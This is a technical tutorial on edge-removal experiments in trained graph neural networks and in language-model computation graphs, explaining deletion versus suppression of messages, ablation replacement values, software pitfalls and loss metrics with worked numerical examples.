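# Edge-removal experiments: testing whether a trained model depends on graph structure

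## What an edge-removal experiment is

An edge-removal experiment tests whether a trained machine-learning model depends on particular connections in a graph. The experimenter deletes some of the connections, keeps the model's parameters fixed, and measures how much worse the predictions become. Researchers run such tests on models of road traffic, molecules and legal documents, and on the connections between components inside language models. The procedure takes only a few lines of code, but a rise in error after removal can have several explanations.

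### Graphs and adjacency matrices

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each joining two nodes. *Everything is Connected* (Veličković, 2023) gives molecules, social networks and transportation networks as prominent examples. In a molecule, the atoms are the nodes and the bonds are the edges. Some edges have a direction, such as a citation, which runs from the citing article to the cited one. Others, such as chemical bonds, do not. A node's degree is the number of edges that meet at it, and a hub is a node with an unusually high degree.

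The adjacency matrix, A, stores all this in a table with one row and one column per node. An entry is nonzero when an edge joins the pair. Take four nodes, a, b, c and d, with undirected edges a–b, a–c, b–c and c–d:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Row c adds up to 3, the degree of c. Each undirected edge fills two entries, one per direction. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, call each direction an arc. Zeroing only the entry for d to c stops information from flowing from d to c, but it can still flow from c to d.

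### How a graph neural network uses the edges

A graph neural network (GNN) keeps a list of numbers for each node, the node's representation, and updates it layer by layer with messages from the node's neighbours. *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017) put this into a general form that covered at least eight earlier models. With the adjacency matrix written in, one layer is

h_v(new) = φ( h_v , Σ_u A_uv · c_uv · ψ(h_u, h_v) )

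h_v is the current representation of node v. The message function ψ computes the message from node u to node v, and the coefficient c_uv scales it. The sum runs over every node u, but A_uv is zero for nodes that are not neighbours of v, so only neighbours' messages contribute. The update function φ combines the total with h_v. Training sets the parameters inside ψ and φ. If the task is to classify a whole graph, a readout function turns the final node representations into one prediction.

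Suppose each node in the example holds a single number and sends it as its message, every coefficient is 1, and each node updates by adding the incoming messages to its own number.

| Node | Start | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 2, without c–d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 3 | 14 | 9 |
| b | 2 | 3 | 14 | 9 |
| c | 0 | 8 | 19 | 9 |
| d | 5 | 5 | 13 | 5 |

In layer 1, node c adds 1, 2 and 5 to its own 0 and gets 8. Node a gets 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, which includes nothing from d because no edge joins a and d. In layer 2, a adds the new numbers of b and c to its own and gets 3 + 3 + 8 = 14. Five of that 14 came from d through c. In general, a model with k layers can carry information across at most k edges.

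The last column repeats the calculation with both entries for c–d set to zero. The value at node a falls from 14 to 9, although all its own edges remain. Zeroing an entry in the input graph affects every layer, and the effects spread to nodes some distance away.

### Training, held-out data and the frozen model

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce the loss, a number that grows as predictions move away from the right answers. Loss on the training examples understates the model's error on new examples, because the parameters were fitted to the training examples. Researchers therefore hold back a validation set, which they use to decide when to stop training or which version of the model to keep, and often a separate test set for the final evaluation. Validation loss is the average loss on the validation set.

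In a full-sized example, *Graph-model gains, edge dependence, and the value of correct claim structure*, Arai and Inoue (2026) predicted which US patents would be litigated within five years of grant. They represented each patent as a small directed graph. The nodes are the patent's claims, the numbered statements of what it protects, and an edge runs from each dependent claim to the claim it refers to. The training set held 639,428 patents from 2004–2007, the validation set 325,251 from 2008–2009, and the test set 219,848 from 2010.

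After training, the experimenter freezes the model's parameters, so any change in its output must come from a change in its inputs or connections.

### The measurement

The experimenter chooses a target set U, the edges whose importance is in question, sets their entries in A to zero, and runs the frozen model on the same held-out examples as before. The result is the loss increase:

ΔL(U) = L(A without U) − L(A)

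A positive ΔL means that the model predicts worse without the edges, and a negative ΔL means that it predicts better. Suppose the right answer for node a in the example is 13, and the loss is the squared error. The intact model outputs 14, for a loss of 1. Without c–d it outputs 9, for a loss of 16, so ΔL is 15. Removing b–c instead changes the output from 14 to 12, but the loss is still 1, so ΔL is zero. ΔL can therefore be zero even when removing edges changes the prediction.

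Many studies report a performance score instead of the loss, so a fall in the score is the counterpart of a rise in ΔL. Arai and Inoue use AUC-ROC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen litigated patent above a randomly chosen unlitigated one. Removing the edges from their five trained models at test time lowered the AUC-ROC by 0.0055 on average, a small effect, but one whose 95% confidence interval (0.0017 to 0.0092) excludes zero.

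That result is hard to interpret on its own, so a careful experiment also removes a comparison set of other edges in the same way. *When Should Graph Attention Be Sparse?* (2026) illustrates how much the choice of edges can matter. Its model learns to give some neighbours a weight of exactly zero, and reaches 72.4% accuracy on the Roman-Empire benchmark. Randomly cutting 45.7% of each neighbourhood instead, the same share the model had learned to cut, lowered the unchanged model's accuracy to 59.4%.

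### What researchers hope to learn

The target set usually comes from a hunch about structure, such as that hubs carry most of the useful information. *NuGraph2 with Explainability* (2025) examined how many connections the hub nodes in a particle-physics GNN need to keep performance from suffering. *Stochastic Dynamics of Large-Scale Motif-Embedded Spiking Neuronal Networks* (2026) examined a similar question in a simulated network of neurons rather than a trained model. Removing the network's hubs delayed its response to a stimulus and made the response less synchronized, while removing the same number of synapses at random left the timing largely intact.

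Other researchers want to know whether a model depends on bridges, the edges that join communities of nodes with many connections inside and few between them. *Post-Training Neural Network Pruning using Graph Curvature* (2026) tests a similar question using curvature, a number for each edge that tends to be negative where the edge links otherwise separate regions and positive inside tight clusters. In trained image classifiers, accuracy dropped sharply when negative edges were removed first, but barely changed while most of the positive ones were removed.

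In biomedicine, the edges often come from a curated database of known interactions, and researchers test whether the model benefits from that expert knowledge. *Informed, but Not Always Improved* (2025) examined such models. In its tests on graphs built from fully connected clusters, two standard GNNs kept their accuracy with up to 30% of the edges removed. However, those tests involved training on the altered graphs, which differs from removing edges in a frozen model. The terminology does not distinguish the two procedures. For example, *From Causal Discovery to Dynamic Causal Inference in Neural Time Series* (2026) uses the term "edge ablation" for a procedure that re-estimates the model after every removal.

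### Three kinds of graph

In the patent study, the graph is part of the input. Each patent has its own edges, so removing some of them changes the data the model receives.

A graph can also be part of the model, as a matrix that specifies which units connect to which. Sometimes the designer fixes this matrix, as in *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (Dhiman, 2026), which uses a network whose wiring follows the fruit fly's visual system, with 45,669 nodes and 1,513,231 directed edges. An adjacency mask M of zeros and ones multiplies the weights W̃ entry by entry, giving W = M ⊙ W̃, so a zero in M removes that connection for every input.

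Other models learn the matrix during training. According to *General Semantic Knowledge Infusion for Spatio-Temporal Traffic Forecasting* (2026), early traffic forecasting models connected road sensors by their distance along the road network, and the field then moved towards learned matrices. One influential model, Graph WaveNet, did about as well with the learned matrix alone as with the distance-based one. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) describes the appeal of a learned matrix, which is built from learned representations of the nodes and can pick up dependencies that the road map omits. But zeroing a learned entry may remove a connection that doesn't correspond to any road.

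The third kind is the computation graph of a network, whose edges link the network's own components. A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, has no adjacency matrix among its inputs, but researchers can construct one. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, treats the token embedding, each attention head and each multilayer perceptron (MLP) as a "writer" that adds its output to a shared stream. The inputs to later heads and MLPs, and to the final output, are "readers". An edge connects each writer to every reader that comes after it, which gives 2,041 edges in GPT-2 small and 43,993 in Qwen3-4B. Each edge has a gate, open or closed, that corresponds to an entry in A. Closing the gate usually replaces the writer's output with its output from a contrasting prompt, because replacing it with zero can produce activations unlike any the model normally computes.

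*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) ran this kind of removal on models that distinguish living from non-living things. Ablating the 20 highest-ranked edges pushed faithfulness, a score for how much of the original behaviour survives, below 0.1 in every model. Ablating other sets of 20 edges did no comparable damage. The highest-ranked edges were found by a search inside the model, whereas the edges in the patent study were facts about documents. A large ΔL in the patent study would therefore indicate information that the model takes from the claim references, while in the language models it indicates a route through the computation.

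### In what sense the test is causal

Edge removal is a causal test because the experimenter changes the graph and observes the effect on the output. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, treat a neural network as a structural causal model, a set of variables in which a fixed function computes each one from others. An intervention replaces one of those functions with a constant and recomputes the variables that depend on it. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a small example in which H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁) and Y = f₃(H₂). Setting one unit of H₂ to zero is an intervention, and the input X then fully determines the new output Y. Zeroing entries of A is the same kind of intervention. The runs with and without the edges differ only in those entries, so no hidden third factor can explain a difference in output.

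*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) places ablations on the middle rung of Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, which runs from association through intervention to counterfactuals about a single case. An ablation shows only that a certain edit changes a certain metric on the inputs tested. It does not show that the experimenter has found *the* mechanism, or that the effect will carry over to new inputs. Removal tests only whether a component is necessary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) pairs it with a separate test of sufficiency, which checks whether the component can restore a behaviour when the rest of the run lacks the relevant information.

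An edge-removal experiment studies the causal structure of the model. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) says that this structure "a priori has nothing to do with the one in the world". McGrath and colleagues likewise decline to claim that networks form causal models of their training data. If a patent model loses accuracy when its claim references are removed, that does not show that drafting a patent with more dependent claims would attract or deter lawsuits.

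Learning about the world requires intervening on it as well as on the model. Allier, Lappalainen and Saalfeld could do this in *GNN Testing* because their "world" was a simulator of the fly's visual circuit. They cut a random half of the simulated synapses, zeroed the same connections in a GNN's learned weights, and compared the two without retraining. For two models trained on noisy data and tested on noise-free data, the predicted voltage traces still correlated with the simulator's at 0.945 and 0.971 on average. Low error after removal is a good result in this design because the right answers change with the graph, whereas in an ordinary edge-removal experiment they stay the same.

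### Ways the result can mislead

- Zeroing an entry can mean structural deletion, after which the model recomputes degrees and attention weights, or message suppression, which leaves them at their old values, and Di Mauro and colleagues show that the choice can change which edges look important.
- A small ΔL may be noise from the particular held-out examples or the particular training run.
- Removing almost any edges does some damage, so a badly matched comparison set can make ordinary edges look special.
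- A model may get the same information by another path: in *Lethe* (2026), the more redundant an edge was, the less its removal raised the training loss, with rank correlations of about −0.99 on three datasets.
- Edges can depend on each other, and Senthil Kumar found dependencies by removing pairs that single-edge tests had missed.
- A graph with edges missing may be unlike anything in the training data, and the model may fail because the input is strange.
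- Reliance on edges does not establish the value of the structure: when Arai and Inoue retrained their patent model with no edges, they could detect no loss of AUC-ROC compared with the model that had the correct ones.

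## What it means to set an adjacency entry to zero

In the formula for a GNN layer, the entry A_uv switches the message from node u to node v on or off. The coefficient c_uv often depends on A too, because many models compute it from node degrees or by comparing all of a node's neighbours. An experimenter who sets an entry to zero therefore has to decide whether to recompute the coefficients on the remaining edges.

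Structural deletion recomputes those coefficients and everything else that depends on the graph. Message suppression sets the edge's message to zero and keeps every other quantity at its value in the intact graph.

Suppose a node averages the messages 3, 6 and 9 from its three neighbours and gets 6. The experimenter then removes the edges that carry 3 and 6. Structural deletion leaves the node with one neighbour, so the average rises to 9. Under message suppression, the two removed messages count as zeros and the node still divides by three, so the average falls to 3.

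Deletion and suppression can also move the loss in opposite directions. If the right answer is 8 and the loss is the squared error, the intact model has a loss of 4. Deletion lowers it to 1, so ΔL is −3. Suppression raises it to 25, so ΔL is 21. An experimenter who deleted the edges would conclude that the model does better without them, while one who suppressed them would conclude that the model depends on them.

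### Four ways of combining messages

The graph isomorphism network (GIN) sums the messages, each with a coefficient of 1. The messages 3, 6 and 9 sum to 18, and removing the first two leaves 9 under either intervention, because adding zero doesn't change a sum.

The graph convolutional network (GCN) multiplies the message from u to v by 1/√(d_u d_v), where d_u is the degree of u plus one, because the model gives every node a self-loop (an edge to itself). In the four-node graph from the previous section, nodes a, b, c and d hold the numbers 1, 2, 0 and 5. Before the edge c–d is removed, degree plus one is 3 for a and b and 4 for c, so the coefficient on the messages from a and b to c is 1/√12, or 0.289. Suppression keeps that coefficient, and c receives (1 + 2)/√12 = 0.866. Deletion lowers c's degree plus one to 3, which raises the coefficient to 1/3, so c receives 1. Deletion also raises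 the coefficient on the message from c to a, although a has lost no edge.

GATv2, a graph attention network, computes a score for each neighbour and converts the scores to weights with a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials so that the weights add up to 1. If three neighbours have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, deleting the first raises the others to 0.6 and 0.4. Suppressing the first leaves all three weights unchanged, and its weight of 0.5 is applied to a message of zero.

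Mean aggregation, as in the opening example, is an option in a model called GraphSAGE. Di Mauro and colleagues compared these layer types on untrained models and a small irregular graph. They tried every possible set of removed edges and recorded the largest difference in a logit between the two interventions. A logit is the raw score a model gives a class before converting scores to probabilities.

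| Layer | Largest difference in logit |
|---|---|
| GIN, sum | 0.000 |
| GraphSAGE, sum | 0.000 |
| GraphSAGE, mean | 0.410 |
| GCN, degree normalization | 0.605 |
| GATv2, attention | 0.715 |

The two GraphSAGE models had the same weights, so the whole 0.410 comes from averaging instead of adding.

### When the two interventions agree

Di Mauro and colleagues prove that deletion and suppression always give the same output if every layer meets two conditions and the readout uses only the final node representations:

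- The aggregator absorbs zeros, meaning that an extra message of zero never changes its result. A sum does this, but a mean does not, because each zero enlarges the denominator.
- The coefficients do not depend on which edges exist, so removing some edges leaves the coefficients on the others unchanged. GIN's constant coefficients qualify, but those of GCN and GATv2 do not.

The proof goes layer by layer. Both runs start with the same node features. If the representations are equal when they enter a layer, then each surviving edge carries the same message in both runs, with the same coefficient, because the coefficients don't depend on the removed edges. The suppressed run also aggregates some zeros, which don't change the result. The representations are therefore equal when they leave the layer, and the same argument applies to the next one.

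These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. A layer that multiplies each of a node's n messages by n and then takes the mean violates both conditions, but the factors of n cancel, leaving the sum of the messages, so the interventions have the same effect.

When a layer with a sum violates the condition on coefficients, the gap between the interventions has an exact formula at the first layer:

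Δ_v = Σ_u [ c_uv(after deletion) − c_uv(before) ] · ψ(x_u, x_v)

Here x_u and x_v are the nodes' input features, and the sum runs only over the remaining edges. The removed edges contribute nothing under either intervention, so the whole gap comes from edges the experimenter did not select for removal. In the GCN example, the gap at node c is (0.333 − 0.289) × (1 + 2), or 0.134, which is the difference between 1 and 0.866. From the second layer on, the messages can also differ.

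A large change in the coefficients does not guarantee a large gap. If two messages have values 1 and −1 and both their coefficients rise by 2, the effects cancel and the gap is zero. If a single message has value 1 and its coefficient rises by only 1, the gap is 1. An experimenter therefore can't estimate the gap from the change in degrees alone and has to run both interventions.

### Does the choice change which edges look important?

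The main experiment by Di Mauro and colleagues concerns methods that rank a graph's edges by their importance to a prediction. These methods switch edges off, at least partly, to compute their scores. Researchers often check the resulting ranking by removing the top edges and measuring how much the output changes. Edges can be either deleted or suppressed at each of these two steps, and the experiment tested all four combinations.

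The ranking method was Integrated Gradients, which puts a gate on each edge, opens all the gates gradually from 0 to 1, and adds up how strongly the output responds to each gate along the way. In one ranking, the gates acted before the model computed degrees or attention weights, which corresponds to deletion. In the other, the gates multiplied the finished messages, which corresponds to suppression.

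The researchers then removed the top 10% of arcs from each ranking, then 20%, and so on up to 50%, and recorded how far the logit of the intact model's predicted class fell. The ranking's score, F, is the area under the curve of these falls. Since the predicted class may be wrong, F measures a change in output rather than a rise in loss.

| | Tested by deletion | Tested by suppression |
|---|---|---|
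| Ranking built by deletion | F_SS | F_SM |
| Ranking built by suppression | F_MS | F_MM |

Two differences summarize the table. C_S = F_SS − F_MS is the advantage of the deletion ranking when the test uses deletion, and C_M = F_MM − F_SM is the advantage of the suppression ranking when the test uses suppression. Their sum, D, is the interaction. If D is positive, the rankings do relatively better under the intervention used to build them. The researchers call the stricter result, in which C_S and C_M are both positive, "matched superiority".

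The researchers used nine datasets for classifying whole graphs: four synthetic, four molecular and one from a social network. They trained GIN and GCN on all nine and GATv2 on four, which made 22 combinations of dataset and architecture. For each combination, they trained 40 models, using ten random seeds at each depth from two to five layers, and tested each model on up to 50 graphs. They excluded the Tox21 models from the main analysis because these gave nearly the same answer for every molecule. That left 11 combinations with GCN or GATv2.

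The nine GIN combinations served as a control because, in theory, the two interventions give the same result for GIN. The largest difference between the two results was about 0.000009, which is small enough to be rounding error and suggests that the code carries out both interventions correctly.

The interaction was positive in 10 of the 11 combinations, and nine showed matched superiority. These four show the range, including both exceptions:

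| Dataset and model | C_S | C_M | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.491 | 1.632 | 3.123 |
| BACE, GATv2 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.533 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 | 1.131 |
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 | −0.263 |

In Synth-Dist, the label depends on the distance between two identical shapes in a random graph. The suppression ranking did better on both tests, so D was positive without matched superiority. In BA-2Motifs, the label depends on which of two small shapes is attached to a random graph. The 95% confidence interval for the average D ran from −0.561 to 0.064, but D varied with depth. It was 0.43 with two layers and −0.92 with four.

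The count also depends on which output measure the researchers used. When they replaced the logit with the predicted class's margin over the other classes, the interaction held in nine combinations and matched superiority in eight. When they used the predicted probability, the counts were again ten and nine, but the exception was a different dataset.

A smaller check is closer to an ordinary edge-removal experiment, in which the edges to remove are fixed in advance. The researchers took a single ranking from GNNExplainer, a method that learns a mask over the edges, and removed the same edges by deletion and by suppression. The areas differed detectably in seven of the 11 combinations. Suppression had the larger effect in five and deletion in two, so neither intervention consistently has the larger effect. When the researchers built GNNExplainer rankings with both interventions, only four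 combinations showed matched superiority. Repeated runs of GNNExplainer often ranked the same graph's edges differently, and the researchers treat this part as exploratory.

The researchers also note that all nine tasks classify whole graphs. The three GATv2 combinations all involve molecules, so the effect of attention can't be separated from the effect of chemistry. Ten seeds give only approximate confidence intervals. The researchers added datasets and chose the logit as their main measure after discarding an earlier run, so they do not present the study as a clean preregistration. They do not claim that either intervention is the correct one, or that a larger area means a better explanation.

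### Where the code can change the experiment

Software often determines which intervention is performed without notifying the user. In a GCN, this depends on whether the entry is set to zero before or after normalization. PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.gcn_conv*, from a popular library for building GNNs, computes each node's degree by summing its edge weights, so setting an input weight to zero lowers the degrees exactly as deletion would. But the library also has a transform, in *gcn_norm.py*, that normalizes the matrix in advance and stores the result as edge weights. If the model uses these stored weights without normalizing them again, setting one to zero suppresses a message and leaves the other coefficients unchanged.

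The GCN layer also has a "cached" option, intended for tasks with one fixed graph. With this option on, the layer stores its normalized matrix on the first run and reuses it afterwards. If the first run used the intact graph, later removals have no effect, and ΔL is exactly zero for every target set.

PyTorch Geometric's explanation tools use an edge mask that multiplies the finished messages, according to the library's *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.message_passing*, so the mask performs suppression in every type of layer. The function that installs the mask, in PyTorch Geometric's *utils.py*, applies the same mask to every layer and by default passes its values through a sigmoid, which turns 0 into 0.5 and 1 into 0.73. An experimenter who supplies zeros and ones without turning off the sigmoid will halve the target messages instead of removing them, and will weaken all the others.

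A different mistake in attention layers is to set an edge's score to zero before the softmax. The edge then keeps a positive weight, because e⁰ = 1. Suppose a node's three neighbours have scores of 1, 0.5 and −2. The third gets 3% of the attention, but trying to remove it by setting its score to zero raises its share to 19%. The correct score is minus infinity, because e^(−∞) = 0. The annotated code in *Graph Attention Networks v2 (GATv2)* uses this value wherever the adjacency matrix has a zero.

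Another option is to set the weight itself to zero after the softmax. *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) shows in a short derivation that this matches the minus-infinity method if the remaining weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. Without rescaling, the result is message suppression rather than structural deletion.

The rescaling can make a large difference. Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026), in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, studied nine language models, in which attention weights link each token to earlier ones. They kept only the N highest weights in each attention operation, set the rest to zero, and looked for the smallest N that kept the rise in loss within a chosen tolerance. Rescaling the remaining weights could substantially reduce this N. Some of the damage without rescaling therefore came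 from the lower total weight rather than from losing the discarded tokens' content.

#### One direction or both

Code that removes entries at random may treat the two arcs of an undirected edge separately. The edge-dropping function in PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.utils.dropout* does this unless the user turns on the "force_undirected" option. If each arc has a 10% chance of removal, 18% of the undirected edges lose one direction but still carry messages in the other, and only 1% lose both. In a GCN, the library computes degrees from incoming arcs only, so removing the arc from d to c lowers the degree of c but not that of d.

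Di Mauro and colleagues ranked and removed single arcs in their main analysis, then repeated it with each edge's two arcs treated as one unit. In the repeat, the interaction and matched superiority appeared in all 11 combinations. In BA-2Motifs, the dataset that had lacked a clear interaction, D changed from −0.263 to 0.332 (confidence interval 0.177 to 0.488). An experimenter can remove single arcs to study which way information flows, but should remove both to study a symmetric relation, such as a chemical bond.

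#### Self-loops and features from the old graph

GCN and GATv2 layers in PyTorch Geometric add self-loops by default. In a GCN, a node's own representation enters its update only through the self-loop, so code that zeroes a whole row of the matrix after adding self-loops also removes the node's own contribution. Even if the self-loops stay, their coefficients depend on the intervention. If every ordinary edge in the four-node example is removed, the coefficient of node c's self-loop stays at 1/4 under suppression but rises to 1 under deletion.

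In a GATv2 layer whose edges have features, the self-loop needs a feature too. By default, PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.gatv2_conv* uses the average of the features on the node's incoming edges. Deleting one of those edges changes this average and therefore the self-loop's attention score.

Other quantities are computed from the graph but given to the model as ordinary inputs, which its layers do not recompute. The nodes in the social-network dataset had no features, so Di Mauro and colleagues used each node's degree as its feature. Their structural deletion left these features unchanged, so a node with two remaining edges could still have a feature value of ten. The same problem can arise with positional encodings, which are numbers that describe where a node sits in the graph, and with edge features such as the number of neighbours two nodes share. An experimenter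 who wants to know what the model would predict for a graph that never had the edges should recompute all of these inputs. Under message suppression, they should keep their old values.

### Replacing the message instead of silencing it

A message of zero may itself be unusual for the model, and deletion can leave nodes with far fewer neighbours than the model met in training, a problem that a later section covers. Schlichtkrull, De Cao and Titov (2020), in *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP with Differentiable Edge Masking*, avoided both by keeping the edge and replacing its message with a learned constant b:

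m(new) = z · m + (1 − z) · b

If z is 1, the original message m passes, and if z is 0, b replaces it. They used this replacement because many edges may matter only for normalization, meaning that the model needs some message there but its content is irrelevant. They trained a small classifier to choose z for each edge in each layer, replacing as many messages as possible while keeping the prediction close to the original.

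Choosing edges layer by layer also gives information that zeroing an entry of A can't, since that entry affects all layers at once. In a three-layer model that answers questions about several documents, 51.6% of the edges the method kept were in the first layer, 28.8% in the second and 19.6% in the third. The most common edge type made up 73.5% of all edges, and the method kept none of them after the first layer. If zeroing these edges in A raised the loss, that would not show that the model used them only in the first layer.

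### Edges inside a language model

In the computation graph of a transformer, each reader adds up the outputs of earlier writers, with no coefficients that depend on the edges. Both conditions for equivalence therefore hold, so deleting an edge and suppressing it give the same result when the replacement is zero. But according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for a component's output. The main choice is therefore what to send along the edge instead.

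*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains how the common replacements for a component's output differ in what they remove. Suppose a model has to supply the name "Ben" at the end of a sentence in which Anna and Ben are cooking and Anna gives the soup to someone. Replacing the sending component's output with zero removes everything it sends, including whatever helps the model with English grammar in general. Replacing it with the component's average output over many such sentences removes only what varies among them, such as the names. Using its output for a sentence with other names does the same, but also adds information about those names.

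*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) separates two reasons why a replacement can raise the loss. The replacement removes information about the input, and it may also insert misleading information, which the paper calls spoofing. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant that gives the lowest loss. No other replacement that is independent of the input can have a lower average loss, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants. Any loss above this minimum must come from spoofing.

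They compared the methods on whole attention heads and MLPs in GPT-2 small, using a task like the one with Anna and Ben. Their loss measures how far the altered model's predictions are from the intact model's predictions, rather than from the correct answers.

| Replacement | What passes instead | Best constant's loss increase as a share of this method's (median component) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | a vector of zeros | 11.1% |
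| Resampled | the output for a random prompt from the task | 17.7% |
| Mean | the average output over the task's prompts | 33.0% |
| Counterfactual | the output for a matched prompt with other names | 88.9% |

For the median component, spoofing caused almost nine tenths of the loss increase under zero replacement. The counterfactual method comes much closer to the minimum, but it requires a matched prompt for every input, and these are hard to construct for many behaviours. It can also leave useful information in place, because the matched prompt shares most of its words with the original.

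*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) replaced activations with their means. In early experiments, using activations from another prompt made good scores easier to reach but produced less complete circuits. This may be because an edge closed that way still carries everything the two prompts share, which can hide the need for the components that supply it.

The value a closed edge carries can determine whether an experiment finds an effect. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched five language models for the edges needed to copy a sequence of tokens, using common tokens in some runs and rarer ones in others. Edges found for only one frequency range seemed to help slightly more with tokens from that range. This advantage was statistically significant in every model when closed edges carried another prompt's activations, but in none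 when they carried mean activations. It also nearly vanished with zeros, but this is weaker evidence because the larger models then performed close to chance. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well ablating one attention head at a time identifies backup heads, which take over when other heads fail. The method scored 0.603 with zeros and 0.753 with means, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

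The experimenter must also cut only the chosen edge. Replacing a component's output at its source changes the input to every later component that reads it, which amounts to cutting all its outgoing edges. Researchers make the reverse error when they test whether a set of edges is sufficient but keep every outgoing edge of each component in the set. Makou and colleagues found that this raised the apparent accuracy of their circuits by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges.

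### Matching the intervention to the question

Structural deletion suits questions about the graph as data, such as what a model would predict if a road closed or if a patent claim did not refer to another claim. Degrees and attention weights would differ in a graph without the edge, so the experiment should let them change. Message suppression suits questions about the model's computation, such as whether a prediction uses a particular neighbour's message. Holding the coefficients fixed prevents a change in the other neighbours' influence from counting as an effect of the removed message. Replacing the message with a learned constant is better for testing whether its content matters, given that the edge exists.

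For edges inside a language model, replacing an edge's value with its value from a matched prompt isolates the information that distinguishes one answer from another. Replacing it with a mean removes everything that varies across the chosen prompts. Replacing it with zero is harder to justify, because much of the effect can come from spoofing.

A hypothesis such as "the model depends on its hubs" does not determine whether to delete edges or suppress them. Deleting some of a hub's edges in a GCN lowers the hub's degree and strengthens the messages on its remaining edges, which partly offsets the removal. Suppression does not have this effect. Di Mauro and colleagues recommend running both interventions in cases like this and reporting which one produced each number. If the node features are the same in both runs, any difference between the two values of ΔL comes from how the model treats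 the remaining edges.

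## Measuring the rise in loss and its uncertainty

ΔL measures how much worse the model performs after edge removal by the rise in loss, but many studies use accuracy, a ranking measure such as AUC-ROC, or the target logit, which is the raw score of one chosen class. Whether the same removal looks harmful can depend on the measure.

### Loss, accuracy, ranking and logits

The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct class. With two classes, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the correct class's logit minus the other's.

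Suppose removing some edges halves an example's margin from 4 to 2. The probability of the right class falls from 0.982 to 0.881, and the cross-entropy rises from 0.018 to 0.127. The model still picks the right class, so its accuracy stays the same. If the removal halved every example's margin, AUC-ROC would stay the same too, because the examples would keep the same ranking.

The effect of a given change in the margin also depends on where the margin started. Here it falls by 2 each time:

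| Margin | Rise in cross-entropy | Fall in probability | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 6 | 0.002 | 0.002 | stays right |
| 4 to 2 | 0.109 | 0.101 | stays right |
| 1 to −1 | 1.000 | 0.462 | becomes wrong |
| −4 to −6 | 1.984 | 0.016 | stays wrong |

Cross-entropy rises most on examples that the model already gets wrong, so a few bad predictions can dominate ΔL. Probability changes most near the decision boundary, and accuracy changes only when an example crosses it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that discrete measures, such as accuracy and rank, jump at thresholds and do not reflect other changes.

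The choice of metric can also change where an effect appears. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes an experiment that replaced MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL to find where the model recalls facts. The ratio used to measure how strongly the effect concentrated on the subject's last token was 4.33 using probability, but 1.22 using the difference between logits.

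The target logit has a different weakness. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If a removal lowers all the logits by 3, the target logit falls by 3 but the loss doesn't change. This may be one reason Di Mauro and colleagues got slightly different results with the logit, the margin and the probability.

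The experimenter can compute all these measures from one run of the model, so reporting several takes almost no extra work. The experimenter should still name the main one in advance, to avoid picking whichever shows the largest effect.

### Lost information or lost confidence

A rise in cross-entropy can mean that the model has become worse at telling the classes apart, or only that its confidence no longer matches how often it is right. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) separates these two effects by splitting the loss into calibration error, which the best possible adjustment of the output probabilities would remove, and refinement error, which would remain.

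Calibration error can make an overconfident model seem to benefit from losing edges. Suppose a model always gives its chosen class a margin of 4, which implies a probability of 98%, but is right only 80% of the time. Its average loss is 0.818. If removing edges halves every margin, the loss falls to 0.527, so ΔL is −0.291 even though the model makes the same choices.

Refitting the output temperature is a simple check. The experimenter multiplies all the logits by a single number β, chosen to minimize cross-entropy on part of the held-out data. They fit β separately for the intact model and the model without the edges, then compare the models' losses on the rest of the data. In the example above, the refitted models would have the same loss, so the apparent benefit would disappear.

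Refitting β leaves accuracy unchanged, and Berta and colleagues use the remaining loss to estimate refinement error. The estimate is imperfect because a single β can't correct some kinds of miscalibration, such as a shift towards one class. The model must also make some mistakes on the data used to fit β. If it gets every example right, a larger β always lowers the loss, and *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) warns that a calibration set that is too small can make a model more overconfident in this way. The original ΔL still belongs in the report because it measures the frozen model's reliance on graph structure without refitting.

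In *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation*, Lee, Hong and Lee (2026) scored science questions by how the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct behaved on them during training. One score, AUM, averages the right answer's margin over training, and another, EL2N, measures the prediction error early in training. For each score, they took the top and bottom 15% of the questions. When they zeroed 250 random edges out of 84,715 and computed the scores again, the scores moved closer together but largely kept their pattern.

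| Score | Fall in the gap between top and bottom groups | Correlation of scores before and after |
|---|---|---|
| AUM | 26.58% | 0.940 |
| EL2N | 15.95% | 0.898 |

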